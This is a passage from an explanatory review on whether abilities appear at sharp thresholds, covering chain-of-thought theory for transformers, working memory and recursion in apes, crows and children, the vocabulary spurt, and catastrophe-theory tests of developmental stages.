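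He and colleagues also trained models to write a set number of steps, and only those that wrote one step per instruction solved the task. The theorems ignore constant factors, so they don't predict a threshold at exactly one step per instruction. Written steps matter in larger models too. Erasing the notes of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters cut their accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems by 52 to 82 percentage points.

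In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved a counterpart to the space hierarchy theorem without relying on any unproved conjecture. From n steps upwards, even slightly faster growth in the number of steps, such as n^1.01 instead of n, lets a transformer solve new problems.

Earlier proofs that transformers and Turing machines can simulate each other implied only that n^9 steps are better than n, where n is the length of the input. Le and colleagues showed that even n^1.01 steps are better than n. They padded the input with meaningless symbols, which makes the same number of steps smaller relative to the input's length. If going from n to n^1.01 steps added nothing, padding would show that going on to n^1.02 added nothing either. Repeating the argument would eventually reach n^9, which contradicts the earlier result. Padding doesn't work for fewer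 than n steps, so that case remains open.

All these proofs concern idealised transformers, and a proof that a transformer can solve a problem shows only that suitable parameters exist, which training may not find. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, tested seven theories of what transformers can do in a single pass against the performance of trained models. None of the theories matched all the results, and predictions that a task would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy. Several of the theories class parity, deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, as easy, but the trained transformers could not fit even their training examples. This suggests that the obstacle was the training rather than what the network could represent.

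## Working memory and recursion in apes and humans

The theory of computation doesn't predict a sharp divide between apes and humans, but there could still be one if minds store information as whole items, because going from two items to three might make a new kind of thought possible. The anthropologist Dwight Read (2008) argued in *Working Memory* that it does. Read estimated that chimpanzees can hold about two items in mind at a time, and three at most, which is too few for recursion to become a regular part of their thinking.

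The psychologist George Miller put the working memory capacity of human adults at seven items, give or take two. Nelson Cowan later put it at about four when people can't rehearse or group the items. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2021) gives the chimpanzee figure as 2 ± 1. The ± 1, like Miller's "give or take two", is the range one is likely to see in practice, not a margin of error.

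### Why a third slot might matter

The same three researchers explain the idea in a later paper, Manrique, Read and Walker (2024), *On some statistical and cerebral aspects of the limits of working memory*. Suppose an animal meets an unfamiliar creature. With two slots in memory, it can compare the creature with a predator it remembers, and flee if the two are alike. But if the creature cannot reach it, fleeing wastes effort. To judge the likeness in light of this third fact, the animal needs three slots.

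An embedded clause makes a similar demand. In "The mouse the cat chased ran", a listener has to remember the mouse while connecting the cat with "chased".

The animal could manage without a third slot, though, by first checking whether the creature can reach it, and comparing the creature with a predator only if it can. Neither step needs more than two slots. A third slot is essential only when a task can't be split up like this, and some of the disputes over the evidence are about whether particular tasks can be.

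Researchers also disagree about how many items working memory must hold. Cantlon and Piantadosi think the important step is the increase to four. The analogy "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" relates four things, and the shortest nested string that differs from a plain repetition of ab is aabb, which has four letters.

### Nut cracking

At Bossou in Guinea, wild chimpanzees crack nuts by placing them on a loose stone and hitting them with another. Infants can perform each action separately at about one and a half years old, combine two of them at two and a half, and complete the sequence at about three and a half. In records covering 16 years, none of the 22 chimpanzees under three cracked nuts, while 22 of the 29 older ones did. The other seven never learned, although they often watched others do it. One seven-year-old female would put a nut on the stone and hit it with her hand or foot.

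Read suggests that these seven had room in memory for only two of the three objects. At Taï in Côte d'Ivoire, where the anvils are tree roots and flat outcrops of rock, all the chimpanzees crack nuts. Read's explanation is that an anvil that never moves doesn't take up a slot in memory, so two slots are enough.

Some other explanations fit poorly. Lacking a mother to copy is not enough to explain the seven, since two females who never cracked nuts had offspring who learned from other adults. Scrounging doesn't seem to be an attractive alternative either, because no chimpanzee that learned to crack nuts is known to have given it up.

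It is less clear whether the task needs three slots. The psychologist Patricia Greenfield describes nut cracking as two actions in a row, bringing the nut to the anvil and then the hammer to the nut. Read replies that a loose anvil may tilt or wobble, so chimpanzees at Bossou have to keep paying attention to it while striking.

The failure rate also varies more than the theory would suggest. Read and colleagues combined two experiments in which 7 of 28 chimpanzees failed to learn, close to the rate at Bossou. But in another experiment 2 of 5 failed, and in a zoo all 13 did. They attribute the zoo result to the animals' age, since chimpanzees seem to learn the skill before age five or not at all.

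The chimpanzees that succeed are a bigger problem. If nut cracking at Bossou takes three working memory slots, about three quarters of the older chimpanzees there have three. Yet Read finds no clear example of recursive reasoning in any non-human primate, and calls three a "marginal size" for it. On this evidence, a third slot isn't enough for recursion, though it may be necessary.

### Remembering numbers

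Memory tests measure capacity more directly. Kawai and Matsuzawa tested a chimpanzee, Ai, who had learned to touch numerals in order. Five numerals appeared at random places on a screen. When Ai touched the lowest, white squares covered the rest, and she had to touch the squares in ascending order of the numerals they hid. She succeeded 65 percent of the time with five numerals and about 30 percent with six. Kawai and Matsuzawa concluded that she could remember five items.

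In response, Read argues that Ai could still see the first numeral when she touched it and had no choice about the last. Five numerals therefore require memory for only three positions. A chimpanzee that remembered two could guess the next and be right half the time. The table extends this reasoning to six numerals.

| Numerals on screen | Ai's score | Expected if she remembers two positions | Expected if she remembers three |
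|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 50% | 100% |
| 6 | 30% | 17% | 50% |

Ai's scores lie between those predicted for remembering two positions and for remembering three. Read and colleagues favour two, because she had only 20 trials with five numerals, and a chimpanzee that remembered two positions would do at least as well as she did about 13 percent of the time. But 20 trials are too few to rule out that she often remembered three. Her memory also need not have a fixed number of slots. She could remember three positions on some trials and two on others, or her memory of the positions could fade gradually.

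In a harder version of the test, Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007) flashed the numerals for as little as 210 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to scan the screen. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu eventually managed eight numerals with 80 percent accuracy. The result became famous as a case of an ape outperforming people, but people who followed the same training later reached 90 percent.

Inoue and Matsuzawa suggested that Ayumu used eidetic imagery, a detailed mental snapshot of the screen. Read and colleagues therefore don't count Ayumu's performance as working memory. They may be right, but treating high scores as something other than working memory makes their estimate of two hard to refute.

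### Boxes, sticks and pictures

Völter and colleagues (2019) tested whether chimpanzees could keep their memory up to date. They put food in several boxes and let each of nine chimpanzees open one box at a time. The chimpanzee's task was to avoid reopening an empty box. Chimpanzees that did well moved on to trials with more boxes, up to six.

In the hardest condition, the boxes looked different from each other and the researchers shuffled them after every choice. One chimpanzee, Kofi, reached six boxes and opened 5.67 on average before making a mistake. Seven-year-old children in an earlier study had averaged 4.0. Völter and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees perform about as well as schoolchildren.

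Read and colleagues object that this compares the best chimpanzee with the average child. Three of the other eight chimpanzees never got beyond two boxes. The children always had six boxes, so Read and colleagues estimated how each chimpanzee would have scored with six. The average estimate for the eight was 3.36.

The objection is weaker for the condition in which the boxes also stayed in place. Six of the nine chimpanzees reached six boxes, and the estimated average for all nine was 5.50, slightly above the children's 5.3. Read and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably overestimates the scores. A chimpanzee could also score well in this condition without remembering much, by opening the boxes from one end to the other.

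A card-matching game shows a clearer difference between chimpanzees and people. Players turned over cards on a screen to find matching pairs of images. Chimpanzees did slightly better than chance with two or three pairs, but no better than chance with four. People's advantage over chance grew as the researchers added pairs.

An experiment with orangutans and gorillas comes closest to testing for a third slot. Mulcahy and colleagues (2005) showed each ape a grape that was out of reach and two sticks of different lengths. When the apes could see everything at once, they preferred the longer stick only if the shorter one wouldn't reach. When they saw the grape and the sticks one at a time, and each stick was then hidden by a box, they preferred the longer one even if both would reach. But if they saw only one stick and it was too short, they refused it, which means they could remember the distance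 and one stick's length together.

Read and colleagues infer that remembering the second length made the apes forget the distance, which would fit a working memory limit of two items. But the longer stick always worked, so an ape that was just less sure of the distance would also have good reason to choose it.

Lind and colleagues (2023) tested whether bonobos could use the order of two pictures, shown one after the other, to predict a reward. The bonobos' performance stayed close to chance. Manrique and colleagues cite this as evidence against claims that apes have remarkable memory. But two pictures should fit into a working memory with two slots, so a limit on the number of items doesn't explain the result. It points instead to a problem with remembering order.

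### Estimating memory from growth

Read also estimated chimpanzees' working memory from how working memory grows in children. Thirteen sets of measurements, covering ages from 7 months to 12 years, fit a straight line. Children's memory grows by about one item every 19 months until it reaches seven. If chimpanzees' memory follows the same line and stops growing at three and a half or four years, it reaches about two items. Children reach three items at about five, when they can generally understand relative clauses, such as "that chased the mouse" in "the cat that chased the mouse".

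The evidence for a straight line is fairly good, but the line's scale depends on an assumption. The tests used different units, so Read set the end of the line at Miller's estimate of seven items. If the end is set at Cowan's four instead, the same line puts chimpanzees at about one item and five-year-olds at fewer than two. Manrique and colleagues also cite studies that put babies at about three items by their first birthday, years before they understand relative clauses.

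Computer models suggest that the way working memory grows may matter as well as its final number of slots. Jeffrey Elman trained neural networks to process complex sentences and found that they succeeded only if their memory started small and then grew. James Hurford simulated the evolution of language learning and treated working memory as a trait that grows during childhood and reaches its adult size around puberty. Real children may also benefit from starting small, but Read describes the evidence for this as equivocal.

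### One increase in capacity

Apes that learn symbols rarely combine more than two. Records for Kanzi, a bonobo who used a symbol keyboard, contain 12,260 single symbols, 1,294 combinations of two and 129 longer ones. Read, who gives these figures, considers them consistent with a small memory. But the numbers fall about tenfold at each step. If Kanzi's memory could hold exactly two symbols, the drop from two symbols to three should be sharper than the drop from one to two. The steady decline looks more like a gradual increase in difficulty.

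Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a direct comparison between a child and a bonobo. Both learned to use a symbol keyboard and understand speech from about three months old. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of language), while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15.

The bonobo understood more language than he could produce. He could distinguish a request to put water in the Coke from one to put Coke in the water. He had more trouble with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", where he had to remember two foods and a person.

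Cantlon and Piantadosi think such differences come from a single continuous increase in information capacity, the amount of information that a mind can store and pass between its systems in a given time. They predict that apes will have some success even at tasks supposedly only humans can do, and that apes will differ measurably from people on simple tests of learning and memory. They also predict that small increases in capacity can produce new kinds of ability.

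Evidence for the first prediction includes tests of chimpanzees that had learned symbols for relations such as "same". These chimpanzees could judge whether two pairs of objects were related in the same way, which apes without such symbols usually fail to do. For the second, Cantlon and Piantadosi cite a test in which food is always under the odd one out of three objects. To reach 90 percent accuracy, monkeys needed 3,508 trials, chimpanzees needed 2,208, and children aged three to five needed about 203.

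The evidence for sudden gains is less direct. In one study, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys copied one-stage and two-stage solutions to a puzzle box, but only children copied the three-stage solution. The animals may have a limit of two stages, or the task may have become too hard for most of them by the third stage.

Cantlon and Piantadosi propose that capacity depends on the number and density of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. A species' number of cortical neurons depends on how many cells produce them before birth and for how long. This period is unusually long in humans. A small genetic change in timing could therefore increase capacity throughout the mind. They expect capacity to grow exponentially with neural density. Even an exponential rise is continuous, so any threshold has to come from the tasks. For example, a mind that can hold only three items may be unable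 to use a rule that relates four.

### Brain size and executive control

Manrique and colleagues put more emphasis on how the brain is organised. They distinguish "pure" memory, which only stores items, from "executive" memory, which also benefits from strategies such as silent rehearsal. Adult humans can hold about four items in pure memory and about seven in executive memory, while chimpanzees can hold about two in either. On this view, humans can store more items than chimpanzees and can also use strategies to extend that capacity.

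They also argue that brain size predicts ability poorly. One woman had a brain of about 750 cubic centimetres, little more than half the usual size, but an IQ of 112. Men's brains are often up to 10 percent larger than women's, but men's working memory is no larger. A child's brain reaches 95 percent of its maximum size by age six, but the connections that support working memory keep developing into the mid-twenties.

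The comparisons between adults are weak evidence against Cantlon and Piantadosi, who say explicitly that they make no claim about differences within a species. The growth of memory throughout childhood is a better objection, because the number of cortical neurons can't by itself explain that growth if the number is set before birth.

The objection also applies to Read's earlier work, which used brain size relative to body size as a stand-in for memory in extinct human relatives and found that this measure rose with the complexity of stone tools. About 300,000 years ago, toolmakers began to remove flakes by a procedure they could repeat after reshaping the stone. From about 50,000 years ago, a newer technique for making blades became widespread. Removing one blade left the stone ready for the next, so toolmakers could produce hundreds in a row.

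Read counts blade making as recursion, and the procedure does apply to its own output. But the maker can see from the stone where to strike next and doesn't have to remember an unfinished earlier step, whereas a listener must remember the unfinished outer clause while hearing an embedded one. Blade making is therefore weak evidence for the kind of recursion that burdens memory.

### A special human adaptation

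Other researchers think humans acquired a specific new ability. In 2002, Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that recursion is the part of the language faculty that only humans have. In a more recent version of the idea, the new ability is to join any two elements into a unit, which can become part of a larger one. To build "Wendy ate marshmallows", a speaker joins "ate" with "marshmallows" and then adds "Wendy". Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli instead argued that only humans can reason about relations between relations.

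Fitch and Hauser supported their view with an experiment on cotton-top tamarins, which are small monkeys. The tamarins could learn sequences in which two types of syllable alternated, as in ababab, but not sequences such as aaabbb. This could be because they lacked the necessary rule or because their memory was too small to compare the two halves.

Cantlon and Piantadosi object that proposals of this kind can't explain the full range of human abilities. For example, it isn't obvious how an adaptation for grammar would help with toolmaking, or how one for social reasoning would help with mathematics. They also note that crows and their relatives can match pairs of objects by whether the members of each pair are the same or different. This is evidence against a strict version of Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli's claim, although the animals succeed only in simple cases.

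### Nested brackets in monkeys and crows

The best-known tests of recursion in animals use pairs of coloured brackets. A team led by Stephen Ferrigno trained monkeys, children and adults to touch four brackets in a nested order. One list had round brackets inside curly ones, and another had square brackets inside curly ones. The team then presented the round and square pairs together for the first time and rewarded any order, so that participants couldn't learn the answer from the rewards.

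Two of the 24 possible orders are nested, so random touching would produce a nested order 8 percent of the time. At first, the monkeys produced nested orders as often as crossed ones, in which the first bracket to open is also the first to close. After training on two more lists, they produced more nested orders than crossed ones.

Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, gave the same test to two carrion crows. The crows produced nested orders in 80 of 212 trials (38 percent) and crossed orders in 18 percent. Children aged three to four produced a similar share of nested orders.

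With only two pairs of brackets, the animals don't need to understand nesting to produce a nested order. In training, each opening bracket always came just before the closing bracket of the same shape. An animal might remember these links and also learn to touch opening brackets first. After touching both opening brackets, it would touch the partner of the second, leaving only the partner of the first.

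Liao and colleagues therefore trained the crows on lists of three pairs and then mixed the pairs in new ways. The crows produced nested orders in 43 percent of trials. In the hardest tests, which combined pairs from the same position in two training lists, they did so in 31 percent. Random pecking would produce a nested order less than 1 percent of the time.

That is a low standard, however, because a crow that knew only to peck all the opening brackets first would produce a nested order one time in six. If it also pecked the opening bracket of a former inner pair last among the opening brackets, and remembered that its partner came next, its success rate could rise to one in two. Liao and colleagues point out that some lists contained no former inner pair, so remembering those partners could not help. Success on those lists is the best evidence that the crows used a more general rule.

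Even then, the rule may not extend to every depth. The crows trained on three-pair lists before they were tested on them, so they could have learned a rule for only that length. Liao and colleagues chose not to test the crows at a greater depth than they had practised, because even children struggle with it.

### How people produce nested sequences

People use shortcuts too. In a study with the same syllables as the tamarin experiment, people did better as the sequences became longer. Matching each syllable to its partner should get harder with length, so they were probably listening for how often the type of syllable changed.

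A computer can produce a nested sequence with a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first to come out. If it stores 1, 2, 3, it can read them back as 3, 2, 1. A queue returns the first item first, which suits a crossed sequence, where the second half repeats the order of the first. A queue can also produce a nested sequence, but only by searching the list from the start for each item, beginning with the last.

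Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025), in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, taught 100 adults either nested or crossed sequences of four coloured shapes, and later tested them on sequences of six and eight. The crossed sequences were easier, although a stack should make the nested ones easier. Someone who searches a queue to produce a nested sequence should speed up towards the end, because each search is shorter than the last. The times between touches and a statistical model both supported a queue.

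An older comparison of German and Dutch supports the same conclusion. Some German sentences put a series of verbs in nested order, where Dutch uses a crossed order. German speakers found these sentences harder to understand than Dutch speakers found their Dutch equivalents.

Ferrigno and colleagues caution that their sequences are much simpler than language, where an embedded clause also describes the noun it follows. But if adults produce nested sequences by searching a list, apes' lack of a stack would not explain the difference between the species. The length of the list each species can hold might explain it, and so might the number of examples each needs to discover the rule.

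### How to test for a threshold

If recursion needs a fixed number of working memory slots, animals with slightly fewer should fail at every recursive task, however much they practise. Individuals should fall into two groups, and the same memory size should separate the groups on different tasks. If difficulty instead rises gradually, performance should decline a little with each extra item, and practice should partly make up for a smaller memory.

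Training results favour the gradual account. The monkeys in the bracket study improved with more examples. Read also describes capuchin monkeys that never sorted objects into a hierarchy of groups on their own, but learned to do so after four years of rewarded training. Defenders of a threshold could reply that long training teaches a series of small steps, each needing only two slots.

Evidence from people shows that memory matters, but not whether there is a threshold at a particular memory size. Children with better working memory produced more nested sequences in the bracket study. When adults have to remember something else while solving an analogy, they rely more on how the objects look and less on how they are related.

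Language might create a real threshold through feedback. Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that a word can stand for a complex idea while taking up less memory than the idea itself. Someone who knows the word "hundred" doesn't have to think of ten tens. A mind with just enough memory to learn such words could use them to learn more, much as aligned spins in iron cause neighbouring spins to align. Chimpanzees also benefit from symbols, but they learn far fewer, so the process may never get far.

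A direct test would vary memory while keeping the task the same. Researchers could, for example, keep the brackets an animal has already touched lit in their original order, and see whether nested sequences then appear suddenly or become gradually more common. The nut-cracking, recall and bracket studies didn't separate memory from the task in this way, and Cantlon and Piantadosi list causal tests of capacity as future work. They add that capacity is hard to measure because the amount of information a task involves depends on what the animal perceives and how it represents it.

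## Word learning and stages of reasoning in children

Psychologists have described abrupt changes in how children learn words, use grammar and reason. Testing these claims requires frequent records of individual children, since group averages can hide sudden changes.

### The vocabulary spurt

Most children say their first words between 8 and 14 months. They know about 300 words by their second birthday and about 60,000 by age 18, so their learning must speed up. Many psychologists believed that the change is abrupt and happens at around 50 words, and they called it the vocabulary spurt. One popular explanation was the "naming insight", the child's realisation that everything has a name. Others were that the child becomes able to sort objects into categories, or to pick out separate words in running speech.

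Ganger and Brent (2004), in *Reexamining the Vocabulary Spurt*, objected that the usual test would find a spurt in almost any child. Researchers chose a minimum rate, such as 10 new words in two and a half weeks, and said that the spurt began when a child first reached it. But every child has to reach that rate at some point to know 60,000 words by 18, however gradually learning speeds up. Learning a dozen animal names on a trip to the zoo might be enough.

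Ganger and Brent defined a spurt as a lasting switch from a slow rate of word learning to a faster one. On a graph of learning rate against vocabulary size, this switch produces an S-curve, which starts low, climbs steeply and then levels off. They compared the S-curve with a quadratic curve, which has the same number of adjustable numbers, three, and can bend upwards but has no steep section between two flatter ones. They counted a spurt only if the steep section fell between 20 and 90 words and the child's data were at least 100 times as probable under the S-curve as under the quadratic.

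Ganger and Brent's main data came from parents of twins, who recorded daily which words each twin used. They used only one twin from each pair. They also reanalysed earlier records of single children, including those of a girl called Keren, whose mother had published a detailed diary of her words.

| Records | Children | Clear spurts | Borderline cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twins, first 90 words | 20 | 4 | 1 |
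| Twins, nouns only | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Twins, first 150 words | 18 | 3 | 2 |
| Children studied by Goldfield and Reznick | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Keren | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three groups of twins overlap. Counting only the first group gives 5 of 38 children with a clear spurt, or 7 including the borderline cases. Goldfield and Reznick had used the minimum-rate test and found spurts in 13 of 18 children.

This doesn't show that the other children sped up gradually. Keren's data were about 1.2 times as probable under the S-curve as under the quadratic, which favours neither explanation. For one of Goldfield and Reznick's children, the S-curve explained 98.8 percent of the variation and the quadratic 97.5 percent. The reported odds imply that this child's record had at most six data points. With the same quality of fit, about 13 points would have been needed for odds of 100 to 1. Even so, a change that is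 clear in so few children is poor evidence for an insight that all of them supposedly have.

### Acceleration without a change in the learner

Word learning can speed up even if a child's ability to learn stays the same. Suppose a child collects evidence about all words at once, at the same constant rate for each. One word takes one week to learn, two others take two weeks each, three more take three weeks each, and so on. The child then learns one word in the first week, two in the second and ten in the tenth.

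*Defusing the Childhood Vocabulary Explosion* (McMurray, 2007) showed that a vocabulary explosion occurs whenever a child learns many words at the same time and there are fewer easy words than moderate or difficult ones. In Live Science's *Secret to Toddler Vocabulary Explosion Revealed*, McMurray compared the process to filling jars, with bigger jars for harder words.

McMurray simulated a learner with 10,000 words whose difficulty followed a bell curve. This is a reasonable guess because difficulty depends on many things, including how often a word occurs, how it sounds and where a child hears it, and the sum of many independent influences tends towards a bell curve. The learner acquired 1,481 words in the first 2,600 time steps and another 3,966 in the next 600. The rate rose almost twelvefold even though every word gained one point of evidence per step throughout.

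The number of words learned by time t is the area under the bell curve up to t, so the learning rate is the height of the curve at t. The rate rises until the learner reaches words of average difficulty and falls afterwards.

Whether this learner seems to have a spurt depends on the graph. If the bell curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the slope of the learning rate against vocabulary size is

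(μ − t)/σ²

This slope falls steadily over time, so the graph has no steep section between flatter ones and shows no spurt by Ganger and Brent's definition. When the same learning rate is plotted against age, it climbs slowly, then steeply, then slowly again before it peaks. A researcher could easily mistake the steep section for the moment when the child had an insight.

In other simulations, McMurray let each new word make the remaining ones easier to learn, as many theories of the vocabulary spurt assume. Learning accelerated, but it also accelerated when each new word made the others harder. A simulation with 2,000 common English words, which assumed that rarer words take longer to learn, showed acceleration too.

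Children may still have insights that help them learn words. McMurray's result means only that faster learning is not evidence of such an insight. The result depends on the mix of words, because if easy words outnumbered hard ones, learning would slow down from the start.

### A critical mass of words for grammar

Steady vocabulary growth could still cause an abrupt change in something else, such as how a child stores words. Ganger and Brent give the example of a child who knows only one word that starts with m and can say "muh" for "mommy" and be understood. Once the child also wants to say "milk" and "more", it needs more distinct forms for these words, and it may have to reorganise how it stores them just to keep learning at the same rate.

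The critical mass hypothesis is a similar idea about grammar, that children start to use grammatical rules once they know enough words. Marchman and Bates (1994) tested this in *Continuity in lexical and morphological development*. The best-known sign that children are using a rule is an error many of them make with "went", which they say correctly for a while before they start saying "goed". They are unlikely to have copied "goed" from adults, and seem to have learned to add -ed and applied it too widely.

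The hypothesis came from a neural network that Kim Plunkett and Marchman trained on a system like the English past tense. Adding verbs a few at a time eventually produced a qualitative change in how the network processed them. Such a network uses the same connections for all the verbs. It can fit each past tense separately when there are few verbs, but as more are added, those that take -ed strengthen the same pattern, which the network then applies to verbs it hasn't learned and to some irregular ones.

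A simple calculation shows why there might be a critical number of verbs. Suppose memorising a past tense takes one unit of memory and the -ed rule takes 30. A child who knows 20 regular verbs uses less memory by memorising them, while a child who knows 200 saves 170 units by using the rule. The saving grows by one unit with each verb, but the rule becomes the better strategy only when the child knows more than 30.

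The researchers could add verbs to the network and change nothing else, but in children, age and memory increase along with vocabulary, and any of the three could improve grammar. Grammar can also help children learn words. Someone who hears "she is blicking" can guess that "blick" is an action.

Children with unusual development provide better evidence about the direction of the link between vocabulary and grammar. Bates and Goodman (1997) reviewed studies of children with brain injuries, Williams syndrome and Down syndrome. They concluded that grammar never gets ahead of vocabulary, even in Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which adults have surprisingly good language for their general ability. But grammar can fall behind vocabulary in Down syndrome, which Bates and Goodman attribute to limits on how these children process sound. If the two abilities merely developed in parallel,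 we would expect some children's grammar to be ahead. The pattern suggests that children need vocabulary to develop grammar, but that vocabulary alone is not enough.

A graph of grammar against vocabulary could bend upwards without any special point, as McMurray's learning curve does, so a bend doesn't show that grammar needs a particular number of words. The count also depends on how researchers measure vocabulary. Young children understand many more words than they say, so a critical mass of 50 spoken words would correspond to a much larger number of words understood. *Word Learning*, an article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that children may understand some of these words only partly. For example, a child might know that a gazelle is an animal, but not which one.

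### How many things a child can relate

The psychologist Graeme Halford proposed that children's reasoning depends on how many things they can relate in a single thought, which he called relational complexity. Like Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory of information capacity, his theory explains many new abilities by one general limit.

| Things related | Example | Approximate age |
|---|---|---|
| One | Fido is a dog | 1 year |
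| Two | An elephant is larger than a mouse | 1½ years |
| Three | 3 and 2 make 5 | 5 years |
| Four | 3 is to 6 as 4 is to 8 | 11 years |

Halford and his colleagues used this scale to explain why children take so long to understand false beliefs. In a typical test, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and someone moves it to a drawer. The child has to say where Maxi will look for it. Three-year-olds usually choose the drawer, so they do worse than chance. By about five, most choose the cupboard. On Halford's scale, choosing correctly requires the child to relate three things, which we can describe as what Maxi saw, where the chocolate is now and where he will look.

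In *Theory of Mind and Relational Complexity* (2003), Andrews, Halford and colleagues tested this explanation in three studies of children aged three to five. They compared false-belief tasks with tasks that had similar content but simpler relations, such as judging whether another person can see an object. Children found the simpler tasks easier and mastered them earlier. The researchers also gave the children tasks on other subjects that required relating two or three things. Scores on these tasks accounted for more than 80 percent of the age-related variance in understanding other minds.

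Age-related variance is only the part of the differences between children that is associated with age. If age accounted for 40 percent of the differences in scores, the relational tasks would account for at least 32 of those 40 points, but they might explain little about why two four-year-olds differ. The overlap could also come partly from another ability that improves with age and helps on both kinds of task, such as holding back a tempting answer.

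The result also does not show that the change is abrupt. The ability to relate three things might grow gradually, even if the score on a question with two possible answers switches from wrong to right. Some researchers have therefore used a long sandbox in place of the cupboard and drawer. The child points to where a character will look for a buried toy, and the researchers measure how far the answer shifts towards the toy's true position. The size of this shift was related to age, but not to children's scores on two of the usual tests. It is therefore unclear whether the sandbox measures the same ability more finely or measures a different one.

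### How to detect a change of stage

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget argued that children's thinking develops in stages, each with its own way of reasoning. For a long time, psychologists had no agreed way to test whether a child moved abruptly from one stage to the next. *Stagewise cognitive development* (van der Maas and Molenaar, 1992) drew a set of tests for this from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about how gradual causes can have sudden effects.

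Their model uses the equation

x³ − ax − b = 0

where x is the child's behaviour, such as a test score measured from its midpoint, and a and b are control variables. Each stable solution is like the bottom of a valley in which a ball can rest. If a is zero or negative, there is only one valley, and x changes continuously as b rises. If a is positive, there are two valleys for some values of b, with a ridge between them.

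When a = 3 and b rises slowly from −3, a second valley appears at b = −2, but the ball stays in the first. At b = 2 the first valley disappears, and x jumps from −1 to 2. If b then falls, the ball stays in the new valley until b = −2, where x jumps from 1 to −2. This dependence on the direction of change is called hysteresis. Similarly, pure water can stay liquid several degrees below 0 °C, but ice melts at 0 °C.

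The model has eight signs of a transition, called catastrophe flags. They include a sudden jump in one child's scores, a bimodal distribution of scores across many children, few scores between the two peaks, hysteresis, and unusually variable behaviour around the change. In *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, van der Maas and Molenaar (1995) acknowledge that sudden jumps and bimodal scores are weak evidence on their own, because a fast but continuous change can produce both, but they consider hysteresis much stronger evidence.

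### Judging amounts of water

Van der Maas and Molenaar tested the model on Piaget's conservation task. An adult pours water from one of two identical glasses into a taller, narrower one and asks whether the amounts are still equal. Young children consistently say that the tall glass has more. In the model, the glasses' appearance favours this answer, while the child's growing understanding favours the correct one. When both influences are strong, the child can settle on either answer but not on a compromise.

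Researchers put a computer in each of four classrooms and tested 101 children, initially aged 6 to 10, in 11 sessions over seven months. In some items the final amounts of water were equal. In others they differed even though the water reached the same height, so a child couldn't succeed by always answering "equal".

Over the seven months, 31 children used both the mistaken height rule and the correct one. In 24 of them, scores rose sharply between two sessions, within about three weeks. A step fit their scores much better than a steady rise, but this was expected because the researchers had selected these children for their sharp increases and lined up their records at the moment of change. The proportion of children with sharp increases, 24 of 31, is more informative. One child switched from consistently wrong to consistently right answers during a pause of about 30 seconds within a session.

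Some children passed through an intermediate strategy of answering "equal" to everything. This happened 27 times, 15 of them among the 31 children in transition, and seven of those children did it just before they began to answer correctly. They may have discovered that pouring leaves equal amounts equal and applied the idea too widely, as younger children do with the past-tense -ed.

To test for hysteresis, an experimenter rolled a ball of clay into a sausage 10 centimetres long, then 20, 40 and 80, and then shortened it by the same steps. At each length, the child compared its weight with that of another ball. One child thought the ball was heavier until the sausage reached 40 centimetres, then chose the sausage, and changed back only when it had shrunk to 10. But 43 of the 65 children were right every time, and only 11 response patterns showed hysteresis or a single switch. When the researchers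 retested that child, the switch came at a shorter length as the sausage grew than as it shrank, which is the reverse of what the model predicts. Van der Maas and Molenaar called the results inconclusive.

### The balance scale and a gradual model of it

A larger test used pictures of a balance scale with weights at different distances from the centre. Young children typically follow Rule I, comparing only the number of weights. Children following Rule II also compare distances, but only if the numbers are equal. In *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II*, Jansen and van der Maas (2001) tested 314 children aged 6 to 10, and then another 302. They reported four of the five flags they looked for, including hysteresis, and concluded that the change is discontinuous.

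In *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale task*, Schapiro and McClelland (2009) challenged this conclusion with a neural network that contains no rules. Training gradually changes how strongly weight and distance affect the network's output. The researchers count an output above two thirds as "left side down", below one third as "right side down", and anything in between as "balance". The network can therefore become more sensitive to distance for a long time while still answering "balance".

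This scoring can create two clusters of scores without any jump in the network. In one of the tests, all six items had the same number of weights on each side and the same difference in distance. A small increase in sensitivity could push the output past the threshold for a correct answer on all six, raising the score from zero to six.

The original network showed no hysteresis, because nothing in it changed during a test. Schapiro and McClelland added random noise and a simple form of attention to it. After each item, the network adjusted its attention to weight and distance so that its output moved closer to the answer it had just given. If it answered correctly when the difference in distance was large, it became slightly more sensitive to distance and might then also answer correctly when the difference was smaller.

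They compared the network with Jansen and van der Maas's first group of children, using items in which the difference in distance grew step by step and then shrank.

| Pattern of answers | Children | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Became correct as the difference grew and stayed correct | 8.3% | 5.2% |
| Became correct, then wrong again at a smaller difference (hysteresis) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Became correct, then wrong again at the same difference | 3.5% | 5.5% |

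Only seven children showed hysteresis, and for three of them the two switching points were just one step apart. Most of the other children gave the same answer throughout. A gradually trained network produced hysteresis about as often, so hysteresis is weaker evidence for a change of stage than Jansen and van der Maas assumed. Within one test, it may show only that a child's earlier answers influence the later ones.

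The network doesn't match the children in every respect. Before and after these items, Jansen and van der Maas gave similar short tests on which a child using Rule I should score one and a child using Rule II should score four. Of the children who started at one and improved, 57 percent finished at two or three, which suggests gradual change. But 37 percent went straight to four, compared with 11 percent in the network. Schapiro and McClelland accept that a few children may have switched rules abruptly.

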